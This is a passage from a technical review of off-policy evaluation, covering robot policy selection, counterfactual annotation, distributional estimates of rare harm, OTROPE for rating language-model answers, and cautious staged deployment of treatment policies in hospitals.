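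On a real robot that stacks objects, the method surpassed FQE within 200 evaluations. In a further test, the team used the model to pick five of 69 training snapshots of the best policy. All five beat the previous best by 1.6% to 5%.

A bad starting estimate can be worse than none. When the team took starting estimates from BestDICE, the variational power method or importance sampling on the DOPE tasks, trial episodes improved on the initial policy ranking, but ignoring the estimates could give better results. This is a strong practical argument against using density ratios to rank policies on similar tasks.

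The rule for choosing the next policy is deliberately optimistic, whereas a safety test needs to be cautious. The rule adds $\beta$ standard deviations to each policy's predicted value. Suppose policy A has a predicted value of 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and policy B has 60 with a standard deviation of 20. With $\beta=1$, B scores 80 and A scores 75, so B runs next. A cautious rule that subtracts the standard deviation would choose A, by 65 to 40. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller on the robot stops any dangerous episode, but a hospital has no such controller. They suggest search methods with explicit safety constraints as an alternative.

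Later work looks for extra information that does not require running the policy at all. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask experts or language models to judge what would have happened under an action nobody took. Judgements cost money and may be biased, so the problem is which ones to buy. Considered on its own, the first judgement about a context and action does not increase the error if

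$$\varepsilon^2\le(1-\pi_b)\Big(\frac{n_f+1}{n_f}\,\sigma^2-\Delta\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's bias, $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy's probability of the action, $n_f$ is the number of real outcomes available, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\Delta$ is the judge's extra variance.

If doctors choose a treatment 20% of the time and its 10 recorded outcomes have a variance of 1, a judge with the same variance can have a bias of up to 0.94. Doubling the judge's variance lowers that limit to 0.28.

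Compared with using no judgements, the method reduced mean squared error by 21% on synthetic clinical data and by 11% on education data with language-model judges. It covers only one-step decisions and still requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking each of the target policy's actions. Judgements can therefore help when the behaviour policy rarely takes one of those actions, but not when it never takes it.

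### Rare harm behind a good average

Everything so far concerns average value, but a policy can raise the average while badly harming a few people. Suppose current practice gives every patient a return of 0.80, and a new policy gives 99% of patients 0.85 and the other 1% zero. The new policy's average is about 0.84, so with an accurate lower bound of, say, 0.82, it would pass a test that only requires beating the current average.

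*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) estimates the whole distribution of returns. For any level $\nu$, it estimates the share of episodes with a return of at most $\nu$. It does this by adding up the trajectory weights of the logged episodes with returns at or below $\nu$ and dividing by the total number of logged episodes. The method bounds this share at several levels at once and uses those bounds to derive intervals for other quantities, such as the average return in the worst 5% of episodes. With ten levels, each bound could have a 0.5% chance of failing, which keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most 5%.

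Estimating the rate of a rare event takes more data than estimating an average. If a log has an effective sample size of 50, a harm that affects 1% of episodes has roughly a 60% chance of not appearing, and the estimated rate would then be zero. It is safer to estimate the probability that an episode is free of harm, because unnormalised importance sampling then makes the target policy look less safe when the log lacks episodes like those it would produce.

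Density ratios cannot supply this distribution because they describe how a policy's time is divided between states, not how it is divided between episodes. Without discounting, a hundred patients who each spend one hour in danger contribute as much to the occupancy as one patient who spends a hundred hours in danger.

### Patients and language models

Failure on simulated robots is better evidence of how a method will perform in other fields than success is. If a method gives poor estimates on HalfCheetah even when the behaviour and target policies are identical, it would be reckless to trust it with patients. But success there does not show that a method can handle the hidden causes, unrecorded action probabilities and changing practice that complicate hospital data. Testing on hospital data is also hard. In the hospital test in *PERRY*, as in *APRIL*, the reference value comes from a different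 group of patients, in this case those who received high doses of potassium. The 98% coverage rate is therefore encouraging but does not establish that the interval would be reliable for a new policy.

Language models differ even more from robot benchmarks. An answer is one long action, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that make it up. If the ratio between two models' token probabilities has a second moment of 1.05, and we treat tokens as independent, the ratio for a 500-token answer has a second moment of about 39 billion. Almost every logged answer then gets a weight near zero. Companies also often withhold these probabilities.

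*OTROPE* avoids the ratios by comparing meanings. The log contains answers from an older model with human ratings, and the aim is to estimate how people would rate a newer model, whose answers have no ratings. An embedding turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers lie close together. The method then finds the weights on the rated answers that require the least total movement to match the new ones. In its exact form, this gives each rated answer the share of new answers that lie closest to it. If 30 of 100 new answers are nearest to one rated answer, its weight is 0.3. The final estimate is

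$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(g^*(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big)$$

where $\hat g$ is the score from AI judges, $g^*$ is the human rating, $\tilde z_j$ are the new answers and $z_i$ the rated ones. The second term corrects the judges where their errors matter most for the new model.

The table gives the average error in the new answers' estimated win rate when small AI models judge the comparisons by voting.

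| Source of the new answers | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | Correction without reweighting | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people | 0.263 | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.272 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.013 |

The doubly robust method had to estimate its density ratios with a classifier, and its accuracy depended heavily on how the data were represented. Replacing the neural embedding with simple word counts cut its error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.093 to 0.036, while the error of the unweighted correction stayed at 0.108. For GPT-4, the method's error with word counts was 0.105, slightly lower than OTROPE's 0.114. As with the robots, a density-ratio method can perform poorly because of how the data are represented and not only because of the number of dimensions.

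OTROPE's weights always add up to 1, even if no rated answer resembles the new ones, so missing coverage is easy to overlook. Users should check the distances between the new and rated answers as well as the estimate. The tests use models that are now old and cover single answers, not conversations or agents that act over many steps. They also measure average preference, which reveals little about rare dangerous answers.

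### From a log to a release

The benchmark results do not justify releasing a policy based on any single estimate, but they support starting an evaluation by checking coverage. This means identifying the states where the policy would act differently from the log, and how often the log contains the policy's actions in those states. For one-step decisions, *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a tool for this called DataCOPE. It trains several reward models and splits the variance of their predictions into disagreement between models, which more data could reduce, and randomness in the outcome, which more data could not reduce.

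Suppose three models put the chance of recovery under a rare treatment at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all put it at 0.5 under a common one. The total variance of the predicted outcome is 0.25 for both treatments. All of this variance is randomness for the common treatment, but 0.06 of it comes from disagreement between the models for the rare one, which suggests that the log contains too few patients who received it. Sun and colleagues use such disagreement to find the groups of patients for whom an estimate is least reliable. Agreement between the models is less informative, because they can all make the same error when they extrapolate.

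If coverage looks adequate, the next step is to test each estimator on the behaviour policy, whose value we can read directly from the log. DualDICE and GradientDICE would have failed this test on HalfCheetah. Passing it proves little, since there is no distribution mismatch to correct, but the test takes almost no effort.

A density-ratio estimate alone deserves little trust when states are complex. BestDICE tended to rank policies backwards on DOPE, and ratios that look reasonable can still give a bad value estimate. Relying on density ratios is much more reasonable when there are only a few discrete states, because simple counts can check the ratios. It makes sense to also run FQE and a learned model, with settings chosen by one of the validation methods described earlier, and to treat a large disagreement between the estimates as a reason not to deploy the policy.

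Agreement among estimators is weaker evidence than it looks because they all use the same log and can share the same error, as five did in *JUBILEE*. Comparing estimators that rely on different assumptions is a better check than comparing several versions of one method, but a cause missing from the log can bias all of their estimates.

The evaluator should then compute a lower bound on the value of a single candidate policy, using data that played no part in choosing it. This bound should meet a threshold at least as high as the current policy's value. If it does not, a policy closer to the current one may pass. Thomas and colleagues consider policies that follow the candidate with some probability and the current policy otherwise.

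Switching the coin-tossing thermostat fully to "always heat" gives daily weights of up to 16.8 million, and evaluating the change with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 170 quadrillion days of data. A policy that follows the new rule 10% of the time and tosses the coin otherwise heats with probability 0.55, so its largest daily weight is $1.1^{24}$, or about 9.8. Evaluating it would take about 58,000 days of data, or two months of logs from 1,000 homes. Running this mixed policy then produces data closer to what "always heat" would produce, which makes the next step easier to evaluate.

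A trial can follow the same pattern, starting with recommendations that nobody acts on so that experts can look for strange ones. The policy then runs on a few cases under supervision, with a stopping rule fixed in advance, and on more cases only if the results hold up. About 600 episodes give a lower bound within 0.05 of the average return, but they are much less informative about rare harm. If none of the 600 causes harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without harm. Monitoring has to continue after release, since all of these guarantees hold only if the future resembles the period of the trial or the log.

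### When trials are dangerous

There is a serious case for relying on offline estimates when a trial could kill someone. Keeping current practice is also a decision, and it may do more harm. If 10% of patients die under current practice and 8% would die under a new policy, waiting leads to two more deaths for every hundred patients.

A trial might also be inconclusive. With 600 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference in death rates is about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. A log of 100,000 patients whose importance weights have a second moment of 5 has an effective sample size of 20,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points for the new policy's death rate. An estimate from the log can therefore be much more precise than one from any trial a hospital would allow.

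A larger log makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove bias. If doctors gave the new treatment mostly to patients who looked stronger, and did not record why, that selection could account for the whole difference. In *JUBILEE*, hidden traits biased the estimated value of one policy by about a fifth, the same relative size as a fall from 10% to 8%. Randomising treatment in a trial prevents this kind of error.

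Deploying a policy on offline evidence alone is most defensible when the policy stays close to what doctors already do, the log records why they chose each treatment, and a lower bound on the policy's value, computed from known action probabilities, exceeds the value of current practice. Some hospital protocols assign treatments at random within a range that doctors consider acceptable, which provides those probabilities without a trial of the new policy. If these conditions do not hold, an offline estimate can still justify rejecting the policy or running a supervised trial in which a clinician approves every action.
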